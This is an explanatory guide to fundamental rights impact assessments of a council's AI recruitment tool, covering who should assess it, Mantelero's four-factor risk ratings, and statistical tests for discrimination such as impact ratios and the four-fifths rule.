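Lawyers are most useful where modellers think they have already dealt with discrimination. The people Veale and colleagues interviewed mainly tried to control discrimination by restricting the inputs to their models. One tax agency kept an informal list of variables it would not use, including age and location, although the law allowed both. A discrimination lawyer would point out that this isn't enough because the law on indirect discrimination applies to a model's effects. The lawyer should decide whether the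 council's justification for a criterion would be legally valid.

A data protection lawyer should decide which personal data the team may use, and on what terms. This lawyer may well disagree with the discrimination lawyer, since the simplest way to check for ethnic discrimination is to collect data on ethnicity, which data protection law restricts. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026) describes one way to handle this conflict. A European recruitment platform with more than 10 million candidates worked with computer scientists and legal researchers on a method for monitoring fairness. The legal researchers examined where monitoring conflicted with data protection and wrote a set of requirements, and the engineers then looked for a design that met them. In many projects, the lawyers see the design only when it is finished and they can do little except approve it or object.

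Recruiters and the managers of the vacant jobs should decide which criteria count for each job. They also know how people will use a ranking on a busy day. At one police department in the 2018 study, the designers showed officers several predictions and let them choose among the top three. Another department's ethics committee told staff to work down the list in order, which it considered fairest, although professional judgement could always override the system. The council also has to decide whether recruiters must follow the ranking or may skip names, which would let them correct the tool's mistakes but also add prejudices of their own.

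A senior manager with a budget should decide whether to buy the tool, pause it or give it up, and should personally accept any residual risk. Only someone at this level can compare the tool with other uses of the money, such as another recruiter. But managers depend on what others tell them, and even a true figure can mislead them, as the crash predictions show. The modeller found that managers did understand "a 1/5 chance of an accident here tomorrow".

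People affected by the system know about harms that leave no trace in the data. If the council's online form doesn't work with screen readers, blind applicants may give up before they submit anything. A data scientist who compares the rankings of disabled and non-disabled applicants will never find them. At the least, affected people should be able to decide which harms the team has to investigate and respond to. People disagree about whether they should have more power than that.

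### How these people work together in practice

In *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness*, Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023) studied 23 people from 17 companies, including data scientists, designers, product managers and subject experts. The researchers interviewed 17 of them and held five workshops, which 12 people attended.

They found that technical staff tended to judge a model by its output, while designers and product managers understood what worried customers but could not turn those worries into tests. Some participants took the initiative to close this gap, and the researchers call this work "bridging". One product manager used regular team meetings to have everyone review the model's false positives and false negatives for each use. A data scientist working on healthcare worked with user researchers to write a glossary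 that explained fairness metrics through real situations.

Others attached their fairness work to something the company already required ("piggybacking"). One data scientist's company had repeatedly rejected a set of fairness checklists. The team then added its questions to the privacy assessment that every product had to pass before launch, so nobody had to be persuaded to answer them. The data scientist doubted that this could last and wanted management to fund fairness work in its own right. The council will be tempted to do something similar, because the EU now lets it reuse parts of the DPIA in its FRIA. That saves work but makes it more likely that the data protection officer ends up doing the whole assessment.

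Much of the work of bridging departments went unrewarded, and most of the companies did not consider fairness work in employees' annual evaluations. One engineer wrote training material in her spare time, and later felt uncomfortable, as a woman of colour, lecturing colleagues on why fairness mattered. When a designer scheduled another fairness workshop, a data scientist asked whether the team hadn't already done that and found the answer. Deng and colleagues recruited people who had already worked on fairness with other departments, so ordinary companies may do worse. They also did not measure whether any product became fairer.

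In *Responsible AI for labour market equality (BIAS)*, Konnikov, Rets and colleagues describe a Canadian and British research project on AI and bias in hiring, which started with 18 researchers. When the project's leaders asked each group to define bias, they got different answers even from members of the same team. Each investigator wrote down a definition and shared it, and the group decided not to look for a single one. The sociologists later led work on a list of gendered words in job advertisements, which the computing team used to improve its method for reducing gender bias. One of the computing researchers said that they could probably have relied on common sense, but that the list let them define gender bias more precisely.

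Konnikov and colleagues studied their own project when it was halfway through, and they had three and a half years and £508,000, neither of which a council has. In *AI-fairness*, Ciatto, Matteini and colleagues found that asking experts from different fields to agree on one shared method took too long to be practical. They proposed a questionnaire instead. Experts in law, sociology, statistics and computing write the questions, the people responsible for the system answer them, and developers carry out what they decide. This suggests that the council's team should agree on what counts as a good applicant for particular jobs, rather than on what fairness means in general.

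Many organisations do not yet do even this. *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), draws on interviews with people who develop, sell and use AI. According to a summary by the EU's asylum agency (EUAA), *FRA report calls for effective fundamental rights assessment of high-risk AI* (2025), many in the field do not know how to assess or reduce these risks systematically.

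Managers often seem to be absent when people work out what fairness requires. In *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), nine of 26 participants said that technical and subject experts interpret fairness requirements, seven mentioned cross-functional teams, and only four mentioned managers or public authorities. The paper concludes that practitioners largely make these decisions themselves. The numbers are too small to be more than an indication, but if the pattern holds, the people with the power to stop a project often do not help work out what it must achieve.

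### Do diverse engineers build fairer systems?

People often recommend diverse teams on the assumption that women and members of minorities will notice bias that others overlook. *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) tested a version of this in a randomised experiment with about 400 machine learning engineers. Around 80% were taking a university bootcamp, and the rest were freelancers. Each engineer had to build an algorithm that predicted people's maths scores from biographical details like those on a job application, and apply it to 20,000 new people. The researchers knew everyone's real score from an OECD test of adult skills, so they could measure the errors. They also changed the recorded gender of some people, leaving their other details the same, to see whether the predictions changed.

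They assigned the engineers at random to four groups:

- The control group got biased training data, in which some kinds of people were missing or under-represented.
- Another group got data without this problem.
- A further group got the biased data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased.
- The last group got the biased data, the reminder and a short, jargon-free paper on how to correct for unrepresentative samples.

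Biased data was the main cause of biased predictions. About a third of the benefit of better data came from engineers working harder when they had it. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mostly by making them less erratic rather than by reducing bias. Engineers who understood the technical paper did reduce bias, but most did not follow its advice, and their algorithms were worse than those of engineers who received only the reminder.

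Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, members of minorities, or people who scored low on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased code. But two men were more likely than a man and a woman to make similar errors, so averaging a man's predictions with a woman's gave better results than averaging two men's. If two models have errors with the same variance σ² and correlation ρ, the error of their average has variance σ²(1 + ρ)/2. Averaging therefore halves the variance when the errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0) and does not reduce it when they are identical (ρ = 1). Averaging does not remove an error that both models share, such as one caused by training on the same biased data.

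The experiment is good evidence against hiring a few women engineers and assuming that they will prevent bias. It is much weaker evidence about diverse teams, because the engineers worked alone, with no colleagues to argue with, and the researchers averaged their finished predictions. No lawyers, recruiters or applicants took part. Only about 5% of the engineers were Black or Latino, so the result for those groups is particularly uncertain.

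The researchers also decided in advance what the engineers had to predict and which data they had. In a real project, a recruiter might object to the label, or a lawyer might insist on better data before anyone writes code. Since data mattered most in the experiment, people who can get the data changed may help the council more than another engineer of any background.

### Who can stop the project?

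The council could leave the assessment to the project team, or involve a review board, an ethics committee or an outside assessor. These arrangements differ mainly in who can stop the project and in how much the assessors know about the system.

| | Who can stop the project | Knowledge of the system | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project team | The manager who commissioned the tool | High, from daily work on it | Low, since the team wants the project to succeed |
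| Central review board | The board, if projects need its approval | Limited to what project teams submit | Independent of the project but not of the organisation |
| Ethics committee | Usually someone else, whom the committee advises | Often little technical detail | Higher if it has outside members |
| Outside assessor | The client, unless a contract or law says otherwise | Limited to what the council and provider disclose | Highest, although the client usually pays |

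US lenders have the longest experience of assessing this risk, because discrimination in lending has been illegal there for about fifty years. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists. Every participant who worked for a lender subject to these laws described a dedicated fair lending unit. But the unit only advises, and executives may reject a less discriminatory model as not worth the cost if they accept the legal risk.

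Some modelling teams would not accept any loss of performance to reduce a disparity. One specialist found this inconsistent, because the same firms might let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% before they retrained it. The council's senior manager could prevent some of these arguments by deciding, before seeing any results, how much predictive accuracy to give up for a fairer ranking.

Many lenders separate the people who build models from the people who test them for discrimination, and only the testers see data on race. This makes the testers independent, but it also makes problems hard to fix. One engineer described modellers whose model failed a test and who were told only to change it, without being allowed to see the results. Testers needed a lot of time to understand models they hadn't built. At least one engineer left a job partly because of this arrangement.

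Some lenders have loosened the separation. One gives modellers a program that estimates bias without showing them anyone's race, and limits how often they can run it so that they can't deduce the racial data from the results. Strict separation stems largely from US lenders' fear that using racial data in development would itself count as disparate treatment. A European council must also restrict who sees such data, but it can still tell the provider which groups the tool ranks lower and for which jobs.

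Black and colleagues interviewed no one from smaller lenders, and some participants may have described their employers too favourably. But the study shows that an organisation can have a permanent, competent unit and still let executives overrule it whenever they disagree.

Ethics committees are often weaker still. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026), a comparative case study of AI developers, distinguishes "ethics suppression" from the more familiar "ethics washing", in which a company adopts principles largely for show. In ethics suppression, the company may be sincere and have all the right committees, but the committees have too little authority to affect what it builds when competition is intense. The paper recommends making review bodies independent and giving them the authority to escalate problems.

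*SCOR* (2025), a proposed framework for responsible AI, mentions that the software company SAP has an outside ethics advisory board and an internal ethics committee. It also describes a board that can veto a product's release, but only in an illustrative scenario.

A central board, on the other hand, can't watch every system it approves. *Enabling Responsible, Secure and Sustainable Healthcare AI* (2025) suggests a way for hospitals to divide the work. A central committee approves each use of AI, and in the paper's example of a tool that predicts how long patients will stay, named clinicians can stop the tool if it behaves abnormally. Similarly, the council's board could approve its tool, and the head of recruitment could have the power to suspend it the same day.

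Outside assessors often arrive late or have trouble getting information. The Catalan prison service has used RisCanvi, a system that estimates whether prisoners will reoffend, since 2009. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (Russo Botero and Scott, 2025) reports that the justice department commissioned an outside audit in 2023, and that other outsiders who examined the system had only limited data samples. If the council's contract requires the provider to cooperate, that clause should therefore cover outside assessors too.

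For a tool of this size, the project team should probably do most of the work, because it knows the most. A senior manager who did not commission the tool should make the final decision, and the lawyers should be able to bypass that manager and take an objection to the chief executive. Ioana Tuta of the Danish Institute for Human Rights, quoted in ECNL's *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, says the team's mandate needs to include advising against using the system at all. Such advice can succeed. ENNHRI cites an assessment in Rotterdam that concluded the city should not use a fraud detection system, because of doubts that it could be transparent and lawful enough.

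### How much say should affected people have?

Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor in Turin, has stressed the role of experts. DigiMed's *FRA Expert Meeting on Assessing High-Risk AI* reports what he said in Vienna in October 2024, when specialists met to discuss the form for FRIAs. He argued that a questionnaire for non-experts can't work well, because one that covered every way AI could affect every right would be endless, and one that covered only a few key points would lead non-experts to overlook everything else. He preferred a form that sets out a method for judging the level of impact and leaves the questions to people who can adapt them to the case.

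The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and the Danish Institute for Human Rights want affected people to be consulted throughout the process. In their model, those people or their representatives help choose the questions at the start, contribute through interviews or workshops, comment on whether the proposed safeguards would work, and take part in later reviews. ENNHRI also calls for engagement throughout, with particular attention to people at risk of marginalisation. The preprint *Proposing PaFRIA* sets out another participatory process for deployers under the AI Act.

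The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Mantelero's objection to untrained officials filling in forms does not apply to applicants with first-hand experience. A later book chapter, Mantelero (2025), calls for a model that combines expert evaluation with the participation of affected people, and ENNHRI also insists on expertise in fundamental rights. The two sides still disagree about how often affected people should be involved and how much weight their views should carry against an expert's.

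The best argument for involving affected people early is that they know things experts don't. ECNL gives the example of systems that check welfare claims. Migrant organisations can explain that a system may wrongly flag their members because they live in informal housing or have documents that don't match. An expert could find this out, but only by knowing to ask. But applicants can't tell from their own experience whether the council's tool ranks women lower across thousands of applications, or whether a court would accept the reason for it. It makes sense to ask them which harms to look for and whether a remedy would help, and to leave measurement and legal judgement to specialists.

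A veto for a dozen volunteers would be harder to justify, because they have no mandate from the other applicants and may disagree with one another. A city council's elected members can refuse the tool and answer to voters for that decision. This accountability is less reassuring for people who can't vote in the city, such as many recent immigrants, so the council should give their objections particular attention.

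Existing methods vary in how much they help. CECU (2025), a Spanish consumer federation, compared four of them. It found that the Dutch method draws on several disciplines but needs a facilitator to keep the discussion from becoming superficial. The Catalan data protection authority's model has no specific guidance on public participation. The Council of Europe's method includes engagement and an option to stop the project, but its engagement tools were still in development. The draft led by ECNL requires a multidisciplinary group, which must justify in writing how it rated each risk and how it chose to respond.

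#### Selection, payment and token consultation

The council should consult rejected applicants and, through local organisations, people who never applied, as well as the applicants it hired, who are the easiest to consult but know the least about being wrongly turned down. One disabled person cannot speak for all disabled applicants, since a blind applicant and one with a career gap due to illness will face different problems. Rejected applicants may hold back if they hope to apply again, so the council could have someone outside the recruitment department run the interviews and pass on the results without names.

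People should be paid for this work. Russo Botero and Scott say that public participation in FRIAs will need additional funding to be credible and fair, but the price of a software product rarely includes it. Researchers already pay the professionals they study. Deng and colleagues paid participants $35 an hour, and Black and colleagues offered $50 for an interview, though many declined the money because of their employers' policies. An unemployed applicant has at least as good a claim to payment as these professionals. The council should also cover travel, childcare and interpreting, pay small organisations for their staff's time, and check that the money won't reduce anyone's benefits.

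ECNL treats token input with no influence as a sign of a weak assessment. Russo Botero and Scott say that for input to have influence, the organisation has to address the concerns people raise, explain its decisions, and keep open the option of refusing the system. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025) also says the assessment should inform the decision to use a system, not merely justify it afterwards.

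Whether the council can meet these conditions depends largely on when it consults applicants. Before it signs the contract, they can still persuade it to demand a different label, exclude certain jobs or decide not to sign. After it signs, there may be little left to discuss except the wording of the notice telling applicants about the tool.

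## How does the team find and rate the risks?

The team works through five steps. It describes the system and the decision it will influence, lists the groups of people affected, works out how the system could harm each group, rates each harm, and decides which harms need action. The lists of groups and harms probably matter more than the ratings, because the team can't rate a harm it hasn't thought of, but people argue most about the ratings.

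### Describing the decision

The Catalan data protection authority ran a project in which public bodies and companies tried these steps on their own AI systems. *Model FRIA (Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment)*, by Mantelero, Guzmán and colleagues (2025), describes the method and the cases.

One case concerns a system that predicts which university students are likely to drop out. The team wrote down what the system was for, which data it used, and who would see the results: students, teachers, tutors and managers. Thinking about who would see the results helped the team find a risk that analysing the training data would not have revealed. Students would have seen a colour showing how well they were doing, and the team thought this could cause stress and anxiety, so it removed their view of the dashboards.

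The council would follow an application from the online form to the rejection e-mail and note each point where someone could lose their chance of an interview. It would also record how its recruiters choose candidates now, so that it can tell later whether the tool is better or worse than they are.

### Listing the groups

The Catalan form has a question about which individuals or groups the system is likely to affect, including vulnerable ones. The university team answered "Students", which is true but too broad to be of much use. The team had reached the ratings before it mentioned students who had asked for adjustments to teaching, and students who don't identify with a particular gender, whose circumstances the data did not fully capture. Mantelero and colleagues say they published the cases as the participants wrote them, and not as examples of best practice.

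The council's list should be more specific. For example, it should have separate entries for blind applicants and for applicants with a career gap due to illness, instead of a single entry for "disabled applicants".

The list should also include people who belong to two groups at once, which lawyers call intersectional groups. Suppose 100 white men, 100 white women, 100 Black men and 100 Black women apply to an employer. Its tool puts forward 40 of the white men, 60 of the white women, 60 of the Black men and 40 of the Black women, which is half of each sex and half of each ethnic group. A team that checks sex and ethnicity separately will find no difference, although a Black woman's chances are a third lower than those of a white woman or a Black man.

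Courts have missed this kind of harm too. In *DeGraffenreid v General Motors* (1976), Black women challenged a rule of laying off the most recently hired workers first. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, so the rule hit them especially hard. The US court insisted on considering sex and race separately, and rejected the sex claim because the company had hired women before then, all of them white. In *Parris v Trinity College Dublin* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that a rule could not discriminate on the combined grounds of age and sexual orientation if it did not discriminate on either ground alone. EU law has since changed slightly, and the 2023 directive on pay transparency recognises discrimination based on sex combined with other grounds.

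A team can't examine every combination of characteristics. Even six characteristics with two values each produce 64 groups, many of which will contain hardly any applicants. The council should therefore choose combinations it can justify. Older women returning from a career break are an obvious choice if the tool learned from recruiters who valued unbroken employment. The applicants and local organisations the council consults may suggest others.

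### Working out the harms

Mantelero and colleagues look for risks in three places: the AI system itself, the other technology it depends on, and the setting in which people use it. For example, a system for detecting cancer in medical images may work badly because the scanner produces poor images, even if nothing is wrong with the AI. The council's tool might similarly depend on a separate program that turns CVs into text and garbles unusual layouts, a problem the team would miss if it reviewed only the ranking model.

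The team should write each harm as a short scenario with a cause, a group and a consequence. "Bias against women" is too vague to rate, but the team can rate a scenario in which the tool has learned to give part-time work little weight, so women who worked part-time while raising children miss out on interviews. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) also recommends working from scenarios, because the danger depends on how several factors interact and not just on the type of system. It separates "hazard drivers", which make harm more likely, from "response drivers", such as preventive measures, which make it less likely. At the council, old prejudiced decisions would be a hazard driver, and recruiters who read past the top of the list would be a response driver.

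The choice of assessor affects which harms are listed. The people who worked on the student case observed that their approach as data protection officers led them to prioritise data protection, which the law regulates in more detail than other rights. This is a good reason for the council not to start from its DPIA, though it may reuse parts of that document. The discrimination lawyer and the recruiters could each list harms before seeing the DPIA.

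### Mantelero's four ratings

Alessandro Mantelero, the law professor who led the Catalan project, has also written about the method for the European Commission's research ethics team. His *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (2026) advises researchers who apply for EU funding. It is not official guidance and creates no duties, though Mantelero describes the method as aligned with the AI Act. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, points out that the research is older than the document's date of May 2026 suggests. Mantelero consulted the cited websites between January and May 2024, according to a footnote, and the document doesn't mention the Digital Omnibus.

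The method rates each right separately as low, medium, high or very high. To choose a level, the team considers the chance of harm, the share of people exposed to it, its seriousness, and the difficulty of repairing it. The Catalan guide calls these factors probability, exposure, gravity and effort, and defines the levels roughly as follows:

| | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
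| **Probability** | Harm is unlikely or very unlikely | Harm may occur | There is a high probability of harm | Harm is very likely |
| **Exposure** | Few or very few of the people identified | Some of them | Most of them | Almost all of them |
| **Gravity** | Minor harm to the exercise of rights | Significant harm | Serious harm | Serious or even irreversible harm |
| **Effort** | People can overcome the harm without trouble, e.g. by spending time on corrections | They can overcome it with some difficulty, e.g. extra cost or stress | They can overcome it only with serious difficulty, e.g. financial loss or worse health | They cannot overcome it, e.g. long-term illness or death |

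The team combines these ratings in pairs. Probability and exposure give the likelihood of harm, and gravity and effort give its severity. Likelihood and severity then give the overall impact on that right. At each stage the team looks up the result in a four-by-four grid. In the student case, a medium probability of discrimination and very high exposure gave a high likelihood. High likelihood and medium severity gave a medium overall impact.

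The university team identified four rights at risk. It rated each of them first as the system stood, and then again on the assumption that certain measures were in place:

| Right | Likelihood | Severity | Overall impact | Overall impact after measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human dignity | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Private and family life | Very high | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Protection of personal data | High | Medium | Medium | Medium |
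| Non-discrimination | High | Medium | Medium | Medium |

Mantelero and colleagues chose a four-level scale partly because it has no middle level for cautious assessors to choose by default. The university team nevertheless rated all four rights as medium. The overall rating also hides some changes. For non-discrimination, the team expected its proposed regular checks of the data, the profiling criteria and the model to lower the likelihood from high to medium. The overall impact stayed at medium, so a manager who read only the last two columns might think the checks were pointless. The council should show its managers the separate ratings and the reasons for them as well as the overall result.

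In the Catalan project, people with the right experience could finish a first round, including the measures and the second rating, in two or three meetings of three hours each.

### Rating the council's tool

Before any testing, the council might rate the risk that its tool ranks applicants from ethnic minorities lower than it should. The probability is at least medium, because the provider trained the tool on past decisions and nobody has checked those decisions for prejudice. Exposure is very high, because the tool ranks all of these applicants. Together, these ratings give a high likelihood, as in the student case.

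The gravity is also high, since people could lose the chance of a job because of their ethnicity. The effort is high too. The Catalan guide lists financial loss as an example of high effort, and a rejected applicant may lose months of wages. They would also find it hard to put things right, because they probably won't know how the tool ranked them and the council will have given the job to somebody else. High gravity and high effort give high severity, so the overall impact on non-discrimination is high.

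The same tool could have a smaller impact on the protection of personal data. The council might rate both the probability and the severity of misuse as medium, which would make the overall impact medium even though the tool processes every applicant's data. The council would keep the two ratings separate. Non-discrimination needs action first, and the medium rating for data protection does not make it less urgent.

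The exposure rating can understate a risk when the harm affects a small minority. The university team thought it highly probable that the system would misjudge students whose circumstances were missing from the data. But there were few such students, so the team rated exposure as low, which brought the likelihood down to medium. If the council did the same for blind applicants, the risk would look less serious because they are few, even though discrimination law is meant to protect small minorities too.

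The guide measures exposure against the "identified population", so the council can avoid the problem by treating blind applicants as that population. If the tool misreads the text that screen-reader users submit, almost all of them are exposed, and the likelihood rating rises from medium to very high. The council should rate every group on its list this way.

### Why the method does not average

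According to Mantelero and colleagues, a system's low impact on data protection and high impact on freedom of expression do not average out to a medium impact overall. The law protects each right independently, and respecting one right does not compensate a person for the loss of another.

Averaging could hide a severe impact on one right. In this example, low counts as 1, medium as 2, high as 3 and very high as 4. One hiring tool has a very high impact on non-discrimination, because it shuts out nearly all deaf applicants, and a low impact on three other rights. Its average is (4 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 1.75. A second tool has a medium impact on all four rights, so its average is 2. The first tool looks slightly safer, and after rounding both count as medium. If the assessment covered ten rights and the first tool had a low impact on the other nine, its average would fall to 1.3, which rounds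 to low.

The arithmetic is also doubtful because the four levels are ordinal, so they rank harms without measuring the distance between them. Nothing in the definitions makes a very high impact exactly twice as bad as a medium one, so the average depends on arbitrary numbers.

A manager may still want a single overall rating. Using the highest rating would be safer than using the average, since it would at least show the first tool's risk as very high. But it would not distinguish a tool with one grave problem from a tool with five, and Mantelero's method gives no overall rating.

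The method's rule does not prevent the team from averaging the effects on different groups within a single right. If the council gives non-discrimination one rating for all applicants, that rating can hide a grave harm to deaf applicants because the effects on everyone else are milder.

### Points, stages and questionnaires

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment produces a single score from a questionnaire. Each answer earns points, and the total, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the system in one of four levels. In the version in use in 2024, a department that earned at least 80% of the available points for mitigation could take 15% off its score. A system that scored 58% would start at level III, where a person must make the final decision, and could drop to level II, where the system may decide alone. The mitigation points reward general good practice, such as consultation and checks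 on data quality, so a department could lower a system's level without doing much about the harm that had raised it.

Mantelero (2024) criticised this kind of scoring, but it has advantages that his own method lacks. Two officials who give the same answers get the same score, and the score determines which safeguards the department must adopt. A high rating under Mantelero's method has no automatic consequence, so the organisation has to decide what to do about it.

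The Council of Europe's method is HUDERIA, short for human rights, democracy and rule of law impact assessment. The version adopted in November 2024 has four parts. The team studies the context to see whether the system needs a full assessment, plans how to involve affected people, assesses the risks, and draws up a plan to reduce them. To judge a risk, it considers how serious the harm would be, how many people it would affect, whether anyone could reverse it, and how likely it is. Mantelero asks much the same questions, but HUDERIA gives more space to the stages before and after the rating, particularly consultation.

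An early proposal for HUDERIA from the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, would have turned some of these judgements into numbers and added them up. Mantelero criticised that proposal too, though his criticism may not apply to the version adopted later.

FRIAct, developed by a team at a bank and a university, combines two of these approaches, a questionnaire and a matrix. Cosentini, Pollicino and colleagues (2025) try it out on a use case called LoanLens in *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights*. The combination makes sense in principle, because a questionnaire is good for collecting facts and a matrix requires the team to decide how much they matter. The Catalan method also starts with a questionnaire, but Mantelero and colleagues treat its questions as incomplete and expect the team to add its own.

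Mantelero's method is probably the best starting point for the council, because it keeps a grave harm visible and a small team can finish a first round quickly. The council could also borrow HUDERIA's attention to consultation and Canada's idea of fixed consequences. An example of a fixed consequence would be deciding in advance not to sign a contract while any group's rating is high.

### Software and language models

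*APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026) describes a free program that the Catalan authority released for its method on 7 October 2026. The user describes the system, selects the rights at risk, enters the four ratings for each right and lists the planned measures. The program then produces a report with a recalculated residual risk. It is available in Catalan, Spanish and English, and runs on the user's computer without connecting to a server.

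In 2025 the authority said it was designing an application to automate the identification and reduction of risks. The authority warns that the released program's results still depend on what the organisation enters. If the council enters only "job applicants" as the affected group, the report will treat all applicants as a single group.

A team could also use a language model to suggest harms or to draft the whole assessment. Suggesting harms seems the better use, because a model can draw on many published cases of discrimination and the team can dismiss an irrelevant suggestion in a few minutes. But the model won't have local information, such as which of the council's jobs attract parents returning to work or what its recruiters do on a busy day, unless somebody provides it. The team should write its own list first, so that the model's suggestions add to local knowledge rather than replace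 it.

Using a model to draft the assessment is riskier. It can write a fluent reason for a medium rating that nobody on the team has thought about, and a reviewer would have trouble telling that reason from a considered judgement. The person who signs a rating should therefore be able to defend it without the draft. The council should also check where the information goes. Unlike the Catalan program, most chatbots send whatever the user types to another company, which may be a problem if the assessment contains applicants' data or the provider's trade secrets.

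### Trading rights against other interests

Some people object to rating risks to rights at all, because a right is supposed to protect people even when breaking it would be convenient. A company may accept a 2% risk of a late delivery to save money, but it would be odd for the council to accept a 2% risk of discrimination for the same reason.

In Mantelero's method, the team first rates the impact on each right without considering the system's benefits. Only then does it apply a balancing test to decide whether a competing right or interest is important enough to justify the impact. In the student case, the team accepted some intrusion into students' privacy because the system could help with their education. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* follows the same order in its example of a system that predicts reoffending.

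This makes trade-offs easier to see, though it doesn't remove them. To defend a ranking that disadvantages a group, the council has to admit the disadvantage first and then give its reason. European courts approach indirect discrimination in the same way. But if the council learns that the tool marks applicants down for being women, which is direct discrimination, it must stop this however low the risk is rated.

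Mantelero and colleagues' guide makes an exception for features that affect people's rights but are required by law. The team must treat the resulting risk as acceptable, to the extent that the system meets the legal requirement. This exception calls for caution, because a team following it at the Dutch tax authorities could have accepted the harsh repayment rules, which caused much of the financial ruin. An organisation that can't change the law can still record the harm and report it to the people with the power to change it.

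### Would another team reach the same ratings?

The definitions leave room for disagreement. The line between "a high probability" and "very likely" is unclear, and "serious" harm appears under both high and very high gravity. A more optimistic colleague at the council might accept the same facts about the tool but argue that rejected applicants can apply elsewhere, and so rate gravity and effort as medium. Severity would then be medium, and the overall impact on non-discrimination would drop from high to medium.

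The Commission's research ethics team accepts, in its disclaimer to Mantelero's advice, that it is "quite plausible" that reviewers will assess very similar projects differently, including how serious the issues are.

In the Catalan project, staff of each organisation made a first analysis, discussed it with an expert and then with the other participants, and revised it. This discussion can improve a rating, but it also removes the evidence of disagreement. The project was not designed to measure how often assessors disagree. Measuring that would require two teams to rate the same system without seeing each other's work.

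The council can do a small version of this at almost no cost. The lawyer, the data scientist and a recruiter could each rate the harms alone before they meet. If their ratings differ by a level or more, they should find out why. If the recruiter knows something about the applicants that the others don't, the others can change their ratings. If they agree on the facts but still disagree about how bad a harm is, they should write down both views and show them to the senior manager.

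Mantelero and colleagues also want assessors to use court decisions on fundamental rights to judge gravity, which would give different teams a common standard. Teams don't always do this. The university team wrote "not applicable" in the part of the form for the most important decisions and rules on the rights at stake.

### Grading one's own work

The council wants to fill its vacancies faster, and a high risk rating would hinder that. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) concluded in 2025 that self-assessments by providers and deployers are often insufficient, because the assessors lack knowledge and may do only the minimum, according to Riehle's *Assessing Fundamental Rights Risks in High-Risk AI Systems*. FRA (2025) asked for clear guidance on these assessments, which should help with the lack of knowledge. It will do less to stop assessors who are tempted to do only the minimum,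 since an organisation that wants a medium rating can follow the form exactly and still get one.

The second rating, which takes the planned measures into account, is particularly easy to get wrong. The university team found it one of the hardest parts of the work because they had to imagine how the system would behave with the measures in place. The people who make this rating have usually proposed the measures themselves. For example, if the council plans to have recruiters read a sample of low-ranked applications, it may be tempted to lower the likelihood of discrimination before anyone knows whether the recruiters will have time to read them or will change any decisions.

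The council should therefore require evidence before it lowers a rating. Until it has that evidence, it should keep the overall impact on non-discrimination at high and leave the residual risk column empty. Someone with no stake in the purchase should check the evidence and be free to raise a rating as well as approve it.

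## How does the team test for discrimination, and what can it do about it?

The council needs evidence before it can lower its high rating for discrimination risk. Suppose the provider runs the tool on 2,000 past applications to the council, 1,200 from men and 800 from women, that the provider did not use in training. The tool shortlists applications from 360 men (30%) and 168 women (21%) for recruiters to read.

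The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group:

impact ratio = (168 / 800) / (360 / 1,200) = 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.70

A woman's chance of reaching the shortlist is therefore 70% of a man's. The ratio does not show whether this could be luck. For that, the data scientist can use a two-proportion test, which compares the gap with the variation that chance would produce if men and women had the same underlying rate:

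z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of men and women, and p is the overall rate, 528 / 2,000 = 0.264. The bottom of the fraction is about 0.0201, so z = 0.09 / 0.0201, or about 4.5. Statisticians usually call a result significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, because chance alone would produce a value that far from zero only 5% of the time. It would produce one as far from zero as 4.5 less than once in 100,000 trials.

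Luck is therefore a poor explanation, but there could be an innocent one. The tool might shortlist 35% of applicants for office jobs and 15% of applicants for library jobs, whatever their sex. If 900 of the men and 240 of the women applied for office jobs, and everyone else applied for library jobs, it would shortlist exactly 360 men and 168 women. Women would do worse overall only because more of them applied for the library jobs, which were more competitive. The council should therefore repeat the calculation for each type of job. The rest of this example assumes that the gap remains within each type.

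### The four-fifths rule

The best-known benchmark for an impact ratio comes from the Uniform Guidelines, which the EEOC (1978) and three other US federal agencies adopted for judging hiring tests. The agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths (80%) of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact". The council's ratio of 0.70 is below that threshold.

The agencies meant the four-fifths rule as a rough guide for deciding which employers to look at. Many software developers now treat it as the legal definition of discrimination, which *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (Raghavan and Kim, 2026) calls a mistake. US courts have generally declined to adopt it. A ratio below 0.8 may not be enough to start a case, and an employer with a higher ratio can still lose one.

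One reason is that the four-fifths rule ignores the number of applicants. If a firm hires three of ten men and two of ten women, it hires women at 0.67 times the rate of men. If it had hired one more woman and one fewer man, it would have hired men at 0.67 times the rate of women, and would appear to disadvantage men. Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006), in *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact*, ran simulations and found that the rule often signalled adverse impact even when the groups did not differ.

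The ratio also depends on how selective the employer is. Raghavan and Kim compare an employer that hires 2% of white and 1.5% of Black applicants with one that hires 90% and 73%. The first has a ratio of 0.75 and fails. The second has a ratio of 0.81 and passes, although it rejects Black applicants 2.7 times as often as white applicants.

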